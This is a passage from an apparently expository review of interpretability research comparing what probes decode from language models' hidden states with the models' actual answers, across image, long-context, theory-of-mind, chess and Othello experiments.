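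The model's correct answers did depend on the comparison, however, even if they didn't depend on the directions that the probe reads. Zhang's summary that the output doesn't use the comparison is therefore too strong. Zhang identified 32 attention heads that compare the two images, then made them spread their attention evenly over the first image, keeping the total the same. Accuracy on the squiggles fell from 41% to 24%, about what guessing would give. Doing the same to other sets of heads lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

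When the model has to match parts of different objects, the failure comes earlier. The probe at the answer position was no more accurate than the model, but a readout of the hidden states at the marked points was 16 percentage points more accurate than that probe. The readout was given the points' locations, which the model has to find by itself. Still, the image tokens contained information about the match that did not reach the answer position. Disrupting the 32 heads barely affected these answers, which suggests that the model hardly used those heads for this kind of match.

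Zhang then trained only those heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 such questions, which raised accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. This is weak evidence that those particular heads matter, because training random heads in the same layers gave 67.7%, and training a similar number of parameters spread over all layers gave 79.2%.

Zhang got better evidence by copying the attention patterns of the 32 heads from the model trained in all layers into the original model, changing nothing else. In three training runs, this recovered 35–51% of the improvement, compared with at most 7% for random heads. Changing where these heads attend is therefore enough to fix some of the errors, as we would expect if routing was part of the problem.

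### Counting colored blocks

A probe can fail because of its design or a shortage of training data, even when the model encodes the information. Researchers showed Qwen3.5-27B two opposite views of 3D objects built from 10 to 15 colored blocks and asked for the number of blocks of each color. The model got every count right for 3% of the objects, while people did so 93% of the time. At first, probes seemed to do about as badly as the model. Trained on averages over all the patches of each view, with only 100 objects available, they recovered every count for at most 3.5% of objects across 14 vision encoders.

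The researchers then trained a probe on 800 objects and let it learn which patches to attend to, so it was no longer a simple linear probe. It recovered every count for 65% of new objects from the projected features that enter the language model. The first probes had scored low because they averaged the patches and had too little training data. It is unclear whether the counts for the other 35% are missing or just harder to read, because the probe's accuracy was still rising as the researchers added training objects.

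The probe may also have learned to count from the colors of individual patches itself. Fine-tuning the language model on the same 800 objects, with the vision encoder unchanged, supports this concern. The model then got every count right for 68.6% of objects, slightly more than the probe. Much of the original gap could therefore be due to the probe's training on the task.

Learning to count didn't make the model use its counts for other questions. When the fine-tuned model was asked which colors were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when the researchers gave it its own counts as text. On the objects it had counted correctly, it was right 40.8% of the time from the images and 99.4% from the text. Since it almost always answered correctly when given correct counts as text, the failure must have come before it compared the counts. Either the model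 didn't count when the question was about something else, or the counts didn't reach the part of the computation that needed them.

### Finding a value in a long text

Language models can also fail to use evidence that appears in a long prompt. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B a list of 100 pairs of random identifiers and asked which identifier was paired with a given one. They trained a linear probe in each layer, at the last token of the prompt, to predict which pair held the answer. The best layer's probe was almost perfect wherever the pair appeared in the list, including when the model answered wrongly or not at all. In a second task, the model had to answer a question using one of 30 documents, and the best probe again identified the right document more often than the model answered correctly.

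This is stronger evidence of knowledge inside the model than the circle probes provide. The identifiers were random and the probe read a single hidden state, so the probe couldn't have searched the list itself and the model must have done it. But the probe only had to predict a position in the list, while the model had to copy a long random identifier without a mistake. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where information is and using it in an answer are different abilities.

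They also found that the model's answers tended to be less accurate when the right document's position became decodable in a later layer. Like Yuchi and colleagues' results on numbers, this could mean that the information becomes available too late for the model to use. Alternatively, some positions may be harder for the model, which would both delay its search and lower its accuracy.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, made the comparison between probe and model fairer by asking both for the same one-word answer. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds filler text, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and then asks for KEY1. In most errors on this task, the model gave a wrong word from the list of possible values, such as "banana", rather than failing to name a value. When Qwen2.5-3B made such an error with 256 tokens of filler, a linear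 probe on its final hidden state still gave the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Karim and colleagues describe this as a routing failure and measure it with

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here, I is mutual information, V is the correct value, Y is the model's answer and H is the final hidden state. An efficiency of 1 means the answer carries all the information about the value that the hidden state contains, and 0 means it carries none.

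"Routing" refers to a different fault here than in the image experiments. The probe reads the last layer, after every attention step, so information about the right word has already reached the answer position and only the readout remains. The probe's 74% accuracy is compatible with two kinds of readout fault. A bias toward recent words may usually put "apple" just behind "banana", which would be closer to miscalibration, or the model may score "apple" no higher than words that never appeared in the prompt, which would be closer to misalignment.

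Repeating the right value closer to the question almost eliminated the errors. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 correct answers out of 400 to 399, so the model could interpret the question and produce the word. But a bias toward recent words would also favor the repeated value, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at looking up KEY1. Karim and colleagues also copied parts of hidden states between runs and traced the failures to late parts of the model, which fits a fault near the readout.

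## Theory of mind: characters' beliefs in the hidden states and in the answers

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Its standard test is the false-belief task, in which a character misses a change and so believes something that is no longer true. In one story from a test set called BigToM, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, but Noor doesn't see the swap and still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. In the true-belief version, Noor sees the swap and correctly believes the pitcher contains almond milk.

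A model that ignores what the character believes and always answers with what is true in the story gets every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong. Researchers therefore report the two scores separately, and often also the share of stories for which a model gets both versions right.

### Probes and answers in one model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct BigToM stories followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". Each statement has one label for whether it is true in the story and another for whether the character believes it. They trained a linear probe for each label on the output of every attention head at the last token. The table shows the best head's average accuracy (%) over 100 random splits of the data, beside the accuracy of the model's answers to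 two-option questions. Guessing gives 50%.

| | True-belief stories | False-belief stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: is the statement true? | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Probe: does the character believe it? | 80.7 | 76.2 |
| Model's own answers about the belief | 95 | 33 |

The belief probe is about equally accurate whether or not the character knows the truth. The model's answers are more accurate than the probe when the character knows the truth and much less accurate when the character doesn't. The comparison isn't exact, because the probe and the model were tested on different stories, and the probe judged finished statements while the model chose between two options. Zhu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-7B-Chat, which answered correctly 73% of the time on true beliefs and 47% on false ones, but they plot its probe accuracies without giving the numbers.

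Some of Mistral's wrong answers state the character's belief correctly. One question asks whether Juan, who didn't see a cat crush his tomatoes, believes they are ripe or crushed. Mistral picked the letter for "crushed" but wrote beside it that Juan believes they are ripe. Three of the first nine errors the paper prints are like this, so the 33% probably understates what the model could work out.

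The belief probe is harder to explain away than many of the probes for numbers and images. Let x1 be +1 if the statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false, and let x2 be +1 if the character saw the change and −1 if not. The character believes the statement exactly when x1 and x2 match. This is the matching task from the toy model, where a linear probe given x1 and x2 separately fails, so the attention head must already combine the two to some degree. It could do that without a general concept of belief, by linking "does not see" to the earlier kind of milk.

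The truth probe's 98% is less impressive. The true statement always describes the changed state, so the probe only has to detect which of the two states the statement describes.

### What steering changed

Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral's attention heads along several directions, using the method Li and colleagues had used on TruthfulQA. The results on the same belief questions, in percent, were as follows.

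| Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| "The character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| "It isn't true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| "The character believes it and it isn't true" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Steering along the belief probe's direction had no useful effect. This looks like a case of decodable information that the model doesn't use, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality may have masked the change. Steering against the reality signal helped more, and the combined direction helped most.

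The combined direction favors false-belief answers whatever the story, so a higher false-belief score alone would prove little. In DeepSeek, it raised that score from 47% to 74% but lowered the true-belief score from 73% to 63%, and the share with both answers right rose only from 37% to 38%. Mistral's result is better evidence, because its share with both right nearly doubled. The same direction is added in every run, so it carries no information about whether Noor saw the swap. Mistral must already have been distinguishing many of these stories, but a bias toward reality hid the difference in its answers. This resembles the offset in the logic problems, although Zhu and colleagues don't report how well the model's scores for the two options rank the stories.

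The direction also raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on ToMi, a test with a very different style of story, from 63.8% to 71.0%. Mistral's score on a broad exam barely changed.

### Larger models and different prompts

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the comparison to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They probed the whole hidden state at the last token in every layer. Probes for what is true in the story were close to 100% accurate, and reached 95% even on the smallest Pythia model, which supports the suspicion that this label is easy to read from the wording. Probes for the character's belief were most accurate in the middle layers and improved with model size, reaching about 80% for Llama-2-13B and about 60% for Pythia-12B. Training a model to follow instructions raised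 accuracy on the character's belief by up to 29 points, but had little effect at 70 billion parameters.

Llama-2-13B answered only 52% of questions about true beliefs and 44% of questions about false beliefs correctly, even though the characters' beliefs could be decoded from its hidden states. The 70-billion-parameter version answered 90% and 87% correctly, which leaves little room for a gap between what can be decoded and what the model answers.

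The answers of some smaller models are almost no evidence of whether they track characters' beliefs. Llama-2-7B and three Pythia models each scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on getting both right, in all three BigToM tasks tested. Identical scores are very unlikely unless each model followed a fixed rule, such as always picking the same option. When Bortoletto and colleagues applied the steering method of Zhu and colleagues, several scores moved to exactly 54%, which looks like a switch to another fixed rule.

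Bortoletto and colleagues got larger effects with a different steering method. They averaged the difference between hidden states after a desired and an undesired completion of the same story, then added that vector as the model answered. The share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%. One fixed vector produced this gain, which is strong evidence that the model already processed the two versions differently. The gains for several other models are harder to interpret because the paper reports the best layer and strength separately for each score. For example, Llama-2-13B's scores of 85% on true beliefs and 88% on false beliefs come from different layers.

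To test whether the probes had merely memorized their training data, the researchers shuffled the labels, and accuracy fell to chance. But nothing learned from shuffled labels can help on new examples, so any probe would score at chance. This test is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's control, which uses random tags that a probe could learn. The researchers also ran a more useful check, compressing the hidden states before training, and the probes usually kept most of their accuracy.

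The belief probes were also sensitive to wording. Their accuracy generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement, added an irrelevant statement, or specified that the question was about the end of the story. It rose when the story explicitly stated the character's initial belief. The accuracy of probes for what is true in the story barely changed.

### Looking back to what a character saw

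Probes don't show how a model gets from the story to an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces that process in three models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, by swapping hidden states between stories. In each story, two characters fill opaque containers with different drinks, and the model has to say what one character believes a container holds.

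In one experiment, the original story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. In the donor story, the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token from the donor story into the model's run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered tea, so the state held the drink itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered beer, which was not the right answer to either story. At those layers, the state held a pointer to the first drink, and the model then retrieved the first drink in the original story.

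Prakash and colleagues describe a mechanism they call a *lookback*. While processing the story, the model stores a marker beside each drink that records the drink's character and container. To answer a question, it builds a matching marker at the last token and uses attention to find the drink. If the text says one character can see the other, the model adds a marker for that relation and uses it to retrieve what the observed character did.

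This mechanism could let a model answer correctly even when a probe can't decode the answer. For example, a probe trained to identify the drink from the last token at layer 45 would probably fail, while a probe for "first or second drink" would succeed. Prakash and colleagues didn't train such probes. They also studied only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results don't explain the errors.

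### Separating the value from the point of view

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the part of the computation that keeps a character's belief separate from reality. In a typical example, the model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They tested versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and gave the untuned models a few worked examples first.

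The researchers searched for a small group of directions that controls the color. They ran the model on one text where Anna believes the cup is blue and on another where the color is red. When they copied only the part of the hidden state along these directions from the second run into the first, the answer changed from blue to red. They call this part the *value slot*.

Directions found using questions about Anna's belief controlled the answers about reality 89–95% as well as the answers about her belief in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral and OLMo-2, while random directions had almost no effect. If the slot recorded whose color it held, the belief directions should have had little effect on the reality answers, so the slot stores a color without recording whether it is the believed color or the real one.

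The researchers used a second set of swaps to find what does determine it. Suppose the model has read that Anna believes a red cup is blue, and must complete "The cup is", which it normally completes with "red". They copied into this run a small part of the hidden state at the last token of a different text, about someone's belief that another object is, say, green. The answer would become green if that part held a color, and blue if it selected a point of view. The answer became the color believed by the character in the text the model had read, every time. The reverse swap changed answers about that character's belief to the real color, also every time.

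Steele and colleagues call these parts *routers*. The belief router and the reality router are largely separate, since using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the effect. To check that the model normally relies on them, they removed the routers without copying anything in. OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2.2% on reality questions, as the model switched to the competing color. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

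In the same study, a linear probe on the color words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified with perfect accuracy whether each color came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. Yet swapping the value slot at those words changed answers about belief and reality alike. A researcher who saw only the probe's score might wrongly conclude that the model selected between belief and reality at those words. The information may still matter, because a router that selects "what Anna believes" presumably has to find the matching color somehow. Steele and colleagues haven't tested whether their routers work through the markers that Prakash and colleagues describe.

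### The right value and the wrong point of view

These results suggest how a belief could be decodable while the answer is wrong. Suppose the hidden states contain both the color Anna believes, blue, and the actual color, red, but the model uses the actual color when the question is about Anna. A probe trained to read Anna's color would still output blue, and the model would answer red. In many of the image and document tasks, the evidence seemed not to reach the point where it could determine the answer, whereas here both colors could be available and the model would select the wrong one.

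This is an inference from the experiments, and Steele and colleagues don't test it. They created the error by removing the belief router, but they didn't train a probe for the believed color or apply one to the models' natural errors. A direct test would do both and then check whether copying in a belief router fixes the wrong answers.

Some of their other results fit the idea. Given "Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows the cup is actually red", the untuned Qwen2.5-7B completed "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" correctly 9% of the time. Choosing between the two colors at random would give 50%, so the model was strongly biased toward the real color. Prompting it to work out Ben's belief first, and then Anna's view of that belief, raised accuracy to 99%. The idea is also consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that pushing against reality helped Mistral more than pushing toward the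 character's belief.

A model might instead never work out a character's belief. *OmniToM* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could identify what a character perceives but struggled to infer the resulting belief. In that case, the model should answer wrongly and a probe for the believed value should fail, though a probe for what the character saw might succeed.

### Word order and copying

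Critics of these tests object that a model can sometimes get the answer from the story without tracking beliefs. It can copy the color if the story mentions only one, or repeat the last thing it read if the right answer tends to come last. Earlier studies found that models could fail after small changes to a story that wouldn't change a person's answer.

To control for copying, Steele and colleagues put two colors in every text used for their main results and randomized which came last. They also reported accuracy separately for each order, since a large difference means that the model is following position. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% on questions about what one character thinks another believes when the text contained only one color, and 28% when it contained two.

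The experiments also covered beliefs that the text never states. One character paints a cup blue, another paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the models' answers about her belief to match in about 99% of cases. Directions that controlled stated beliefs also controlled these inferred ones, at 74–97% of full strength in untuned models, so both kinds seem to use the same value slot. These controls rule out simple copying and repetition of the last color. But the texts follow a few short templates, and a model could still have learned a narrow rule about who "sees" whom.

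### Model size and frontier models

Models with about 3 billion parameters failed the test with two painters. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter acted last. Pythia-2.8B mostly repeated the last color, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable in either order. Three models with about 7 billion parameters passed regardless of order. Qwen was the only model family tested at both sizes, so differences in training could explain some of the gap between the smaller and larger models.

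Part of it also comes from how the researchers asked. With four worked examples, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 87% regardless of order. On texts that state both a belief and a conflicting reality, worked examples raised the untuned 7-billion-parameter model to 95% but only taught the smaller one to rely on word order. The smaller model could apparently infer a belief from what a character saw, but couldn't distinguish that belief from reality when the two conflicted.

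A larger survey found that accuracy improved more gradually with model size. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models on 192 passages about a character looking for an object that someone else may have moved. They varied which location the passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, and people scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

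A strong preference for one location can hide what a model tracks, as the offset did in the logic problems. Trott and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models' probabilities changed with what the character knows, and found that they did in 14 of the 41 models. Their study doesn't use probes, so it can't show whether the other 27 encode the character's belief.

Within one family, larger models were sometimes more likely to answer according to reality rather than a character's belief. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) followed Pythia models through their training. Averaged over training, accuracy on true beliefs rose from 53% at 1 billion parameters to 64% at 12 billion, while accuracy on false beliefs fell from 49% to 34%.

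Frontier models had solved the simplest theory-of-mind tests by 2025. In Steele and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 each answered all 60 questions about what a character saw correctly. Stronger models have since replaced both, so stories this short are unlikely to reveal a gap between the character beliefs encoded in hidden states and the answers given by frontier models in late 2026. Longer and less explicit social situations might still reveal one, but outside researchers can't probe the hidden states of closed models.

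## Chess: a decodable board and illegal moves

A chess game can be stored as a list of moves, such as e2e4 for a piece moving from e2 to e4. A model trained only on these lists is not given the board or the rules, but it has to track where the pieces are to determine which moves are legal. Researchers can replay any list to get the true board, then check whether a probe reads the right piece on each square and whether the model's next move is legal.

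The probe consists of 64 linear classifiers, one per square. Each chooses among 13 options: an empty square, or one of six kinds of piece in either color. For square i it computes

pᵢ = softmax(Wᵢh)

Here h is the hidden state, Wᵢ has one row of weights per option, and softmax converts the 13 weighted sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

### Deleting a piece from the hidden state

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games. The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in new games, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

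To test whether the models used this board, Karvonen chose a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the hidden states. The list of moves stayed the same. If the model relies on the board that the probe reads, its next move should be legal on a board without that pawn. Over 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0% in the 16-layer model.

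After the edit, 85.4% of moves were legal on the real board, 6.6 points fewer than on the edited one. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only if the pawn was gone, as when a queen moves to c2. Merely stopping the model from moving the pawn would also remove most of the illegal moves, but it would not explain the moves that need the pawn gone. This is good evidence that the model uses the board. Researchers have made similar causal edits in Othello models.

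Karvonen's models also estimated how strong the players were. A probe on the 16-layer model separated games by weak and strong players with 90.5% accuracy. After 20 random opening moves, the model scored 16.7% against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish, and adding a direction for high skill to its activations raised this to 43.2%. The model had apparently been playing weakly because the random opening resembled the play of weak players. Its moves therefore depend on the history of the game as well as on the current position.

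### Opponents that look for illegal moves

Ordinary games cover few of the positions that can arise in chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, therefore set a stricter standard. They call a model *sound* if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s that doesn't end the game

where m(s) is the model's next move and W(s) is the set of legal ones. One illegal move disproves soundness. Testing can't prove it in practice, because there are far too many possible games.

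They trained 24 models, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three of the sets contained random legal moves, and the other three contained games by people or chess engines. The simplest method trained the model to predict the next token, and a second trained it to give equal probability to every legal option. The other two methods were versions of these in which a board probe was trained together with the model. On 10,000 unseen games, the 12 models trained on the largest sets made legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time.

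Each model then played black against several opponents that made only legal moves. The strongest opponent looked one move ahead and chose the move that would lead the model to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Another opponent chose the move that made the board probe's error largest, and a third moved at random. Each opponent played 1,000 games, starting from ten-move openings taken from the model's training data.

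The table shows results in percent for four models trained on next-token prediction. A game counts as failed if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. The ≈ sign marks values calculated from differences the paper reports.

| Training data | Legal moves, ordinary games | Squares read correctly | Failed games: random opponent | Failed games: probe attack | Failed games: strongest opponent |
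|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | 99.86 | 95.5 | 67.3 | 54.1 | 97.2 |
| Same, with board probe | 99.85 | 100.0 | 69.9 | 52.8 | 97.6 |
| 16 million human games | 99.85 | 97.0 | 10.7 | ≈6 | ≈38.5 |
| Same, with board probe | 99.83 | 100.0 | 7.5 | ≈4.5 | ≈35 |

The legality figures are per move and the failure rates are per game, which explains a small part of the contrast. A model that made an illegal move 0.14% of the time would make at least one in about 7% of games in which it moved 50 times. The strongest opponent made the first model in the table fail in 97.2% of games. Of all the model's games against this opponent, 50.2% ended with a wrong prediction that the game was over and 44.5% with an illegal move. Both kinds of error break the rules, but only some of these errors suggest that the model has lost track of the pieces.

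Models trained to give equal probability to every legal option usually lasted longer but still failed in most games. Many suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. These late failures are weak evidence of whether a model tracks the board in a game of normal length.

The models trained on human games seem much sounder, but this depends on familiar openings. The strongest opponent made the next-token model fail in 66.7% of games that started with 20 random moves and 86.4% of games that started with 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model's strong tendency to play good moves usually keeps the game close to positions like those in its training data.

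Unusual positions are also harder for models that learn to output the board directly. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained four kinds of network to output the exact position after every move, including details such as castling rights. The largest versions got the whole position right 99.95–99.99% of the time in human games, but 96.6–99.0% in random games of the same length. A probe's accuracy on ordinary games may therefore overstate how well a model tracks the board in the positions where it makes illegal moves.

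### Does the decoded board matter?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that, in most of their models, the board that the probe decodes has no causal role in predicting the next token. Their main evidence comes from attacking the probe, comparing gradients and checking whether illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board.

The opponent that creates mistakes in the decoded board made the probe less accurate, but as the table shows, it caused fewer failures than random moves did. If such mistakes caused illegal moves, this opponent should have been effective.

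The attack on the probe did have a weak effect that the totals don't show. It drew illegal moves more often than random moves did against 11 of the 12 models trained on random games. Against the first model in the table, it drew an illegal move in 13.4% of games, compared with 9.3% for random moves. This doesn't show that the model uses the decoded board, because the attack may simply lead to unusual positions. An opponent that always played the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability drew an illegal move in 25.6% of games without using the probe. Even if the attack had failed completely, the model might still use the board, because a mistake about a distant rook often doesn't affect the next move.

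In the gradient test, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the probe's board reading and the model's next-token prediction are connected in the last hidden state. They computed the gradient of each one's error, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would increase that error fastest. If the two gradients pointed the same way, a small change that damaged the board reading would also damage the prediction. But the gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.034 in every model.

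This shows that the readout and the probe depend on nearly separate directions in the last hidden state, at least for small changes. The board could still have influenced the move in earlier layers. Suppose a middle layer reads the board from x1 and writes the chosen move into x2, leaving x1 in place. The readout then depends only on x2, so the gradients are at right angles even though the board determined the move. Two random directions in a hidden state of 768 numbers would also be about this close to a right angle. Positive and negative values can also cancel out in the average.

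The remaining test is whether an illegal move would have been legal on the board that the probe decodes. It should be if the model followed the rules on a mistaken board and the probe decoded that same board. For models trained on the largest datasets, only 2–19% of the illegal moves induced by the attack on the probe would have been legal on the decoded board. For models trained on 500,000 games, the figure was 26–58%, so mistakes in the decoded board may explain more of the errors in these weaker models.

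The low percentages are evidence against the idea that the large-data models play correctly on the probe's board. A model could instead use an accurate board but misapply a rule, for example by moving a piece that must stay in place to protect the king. Attempts to move a piece that had no legal move were among the most common errors in every model. The probe, at 97% accuracy, also misreads about two squares per position, so a move that is legal on the board the model uses may be illegal on the probe's board.

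Training the probe together with the model made the board almost perfectly decodable, but the model trained on 10 million random games failed just as often against the strongest opponent. Adding a probe's loss helped in Yuchi and colleagues' number comparisons, where the probe's label was also the answer, but in chess the model still has to work out a legal move from the board. However, the probe reads the last layer, so training may have put an accurate board there without improving the one that earlier layers use.

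Karvonen's edits show how much the choice of layer can matter. In the 8-layer model, 85.5% of moves were legal on the edited board when only layer 5 was edited. When only the last layer was edited, 42.5% were legal, barely above the 41.0% without any edit. A test limited to the last layer could have missed the board this model was using. Balogh and Jelasity's results are strong evidence that their models are unsound, but don't settle whether those models use a board in their middle layers. Editing the middle layers to delete pieces, in positions where the strongest opponent draws out illegal moves, would test this more directly.

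### Different routes to the same position

Legal next moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

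They therefore compare longer continuations, and count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every step a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that should tell them apart.

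These tests were also run on models trained to predict directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every predicted turn was possible, and a linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection 91–99% of the time. But compression scores were only 0.05–0.50, where 1 is perfect. A model trained on shortest routes normally completed 99% of its trips without an impossible turn. This fell to 69% when 1% of its turns were replaced with random legal ones, and to 8% when 10% were replaced. A model trained on random walks still completed 97% of its trips with half its turns replaced, although its compression score was only 0.50. So a low compression score doesn't always mean that a model will fail after a detour.

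The same tests separated two Othello models whose next-move accuracy and probe scores had looked similar. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Some of this difference may be unrelated to tracking the board. In expert games, the order of moves can reveal something about the players, as it did in Karvonen's chess models, so a model could represent two boards as identical and still predict different moves. It may also give a legal but bad move less than 1% probability. But a preference for good moves can't explain why, when 10% of moves were replaced with random legal ones, the championship model completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other model.

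Balogh and Jelasity criticize the need to choose a probability threshold. Their own method avoids this by checking only the move the model makes, but it reveals less about whether the model treats two move sequences that lead to the same position alike.

### Adapting to a new task

A model might also use the board to choose moves but ignore it when learning a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuning models on a small set of labeled games, then repeating the process with many sets of labels. If a model generalizes from the board, it should give two games the same label whenever they lead to the same board, and often give different labels to different boards.

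A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, below the untrained network's 0.84. The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. Models fine-tuned to output the board often predicted a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right moves. Training on moves may therefore encourage a model to generalize from the list of legal moves instead of the full board, even when a probe can read the board. The test can't rule out that the model used the board while playing, because fine-tuning may teach it a different shortcut for the new labels.

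Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in a model that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. After they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its predictions fitted a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the data was encoded. The original model represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token embeddings only roughly, with an R² of 0.86.

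Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to make the models more stable. When a model was given only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given 100 positions, the force was less decodable (about 0.9), but the shape of the ellipse was almost perfectly decodable, and the model predicted orbits more accurately. The ellipse is enough to predict an orbit, so a model without a decodable force may still have learned about orbits. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they haven't shown that a model with a decodable force would use it on a new task.

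## Othello: legal play and a board that a linear probe first missed

In Othello, unlike chess, pieces change owner during the game. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs flip to the player's color. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares hold a disc, but a model has to track the flips to determine each disc's color.

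Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer model on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. In new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

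Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 79.6% of squares right, and the best nonlinear probe, which had one hidden layer, got 98.3%. On an untrained network, the linear and nonlinear probes reached only 73.3% and 74.6%, so the nonlinear probe was probably not working out the board from the moves by itself. They concluded that the model stores the board in an essentially nonlinear form, which made it look like a clear case of competence without linearly decodable knowledge.

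### One disc over two turns

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. They labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. In the best layer, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, compared with 75.0% with the old ones. The new labels suit the model's task because the model predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so it can find the legal moves without representing which player is black.

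A disc on F5 that nobody flips for two turns shows why a linear probe fails on the old labels. Let x1 be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let x2 be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| Disc on F5 | Turn | x1 (whose disc) | x2 (whose turn) | x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| black | white | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| white | black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| white | white | +1 | −1 | −1 |

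The black disc stays black, but x1 changes sign when the turn passes to white. A linear probe for "black" would need a positive weight on x1 in the first row and a negative one in the second. The color is the product x1·x2, so this is the toy model's matching task, which a nonlinear probe can solve but a linear one can't.

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda's earlier account of the finding, describes a direct test of this explanation. If a probe is trained only on odd-numbered moves, or only on even-numbered ones, x2 hardly varies, and black and white correspond to "mine" and "yours" in a fixed way. Linear probes trained this way were almost perfect. They also worked reasonably well on the other half of the moves once Nanda reversed their output.

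Researchers had expected different results. According to Nanda, the researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

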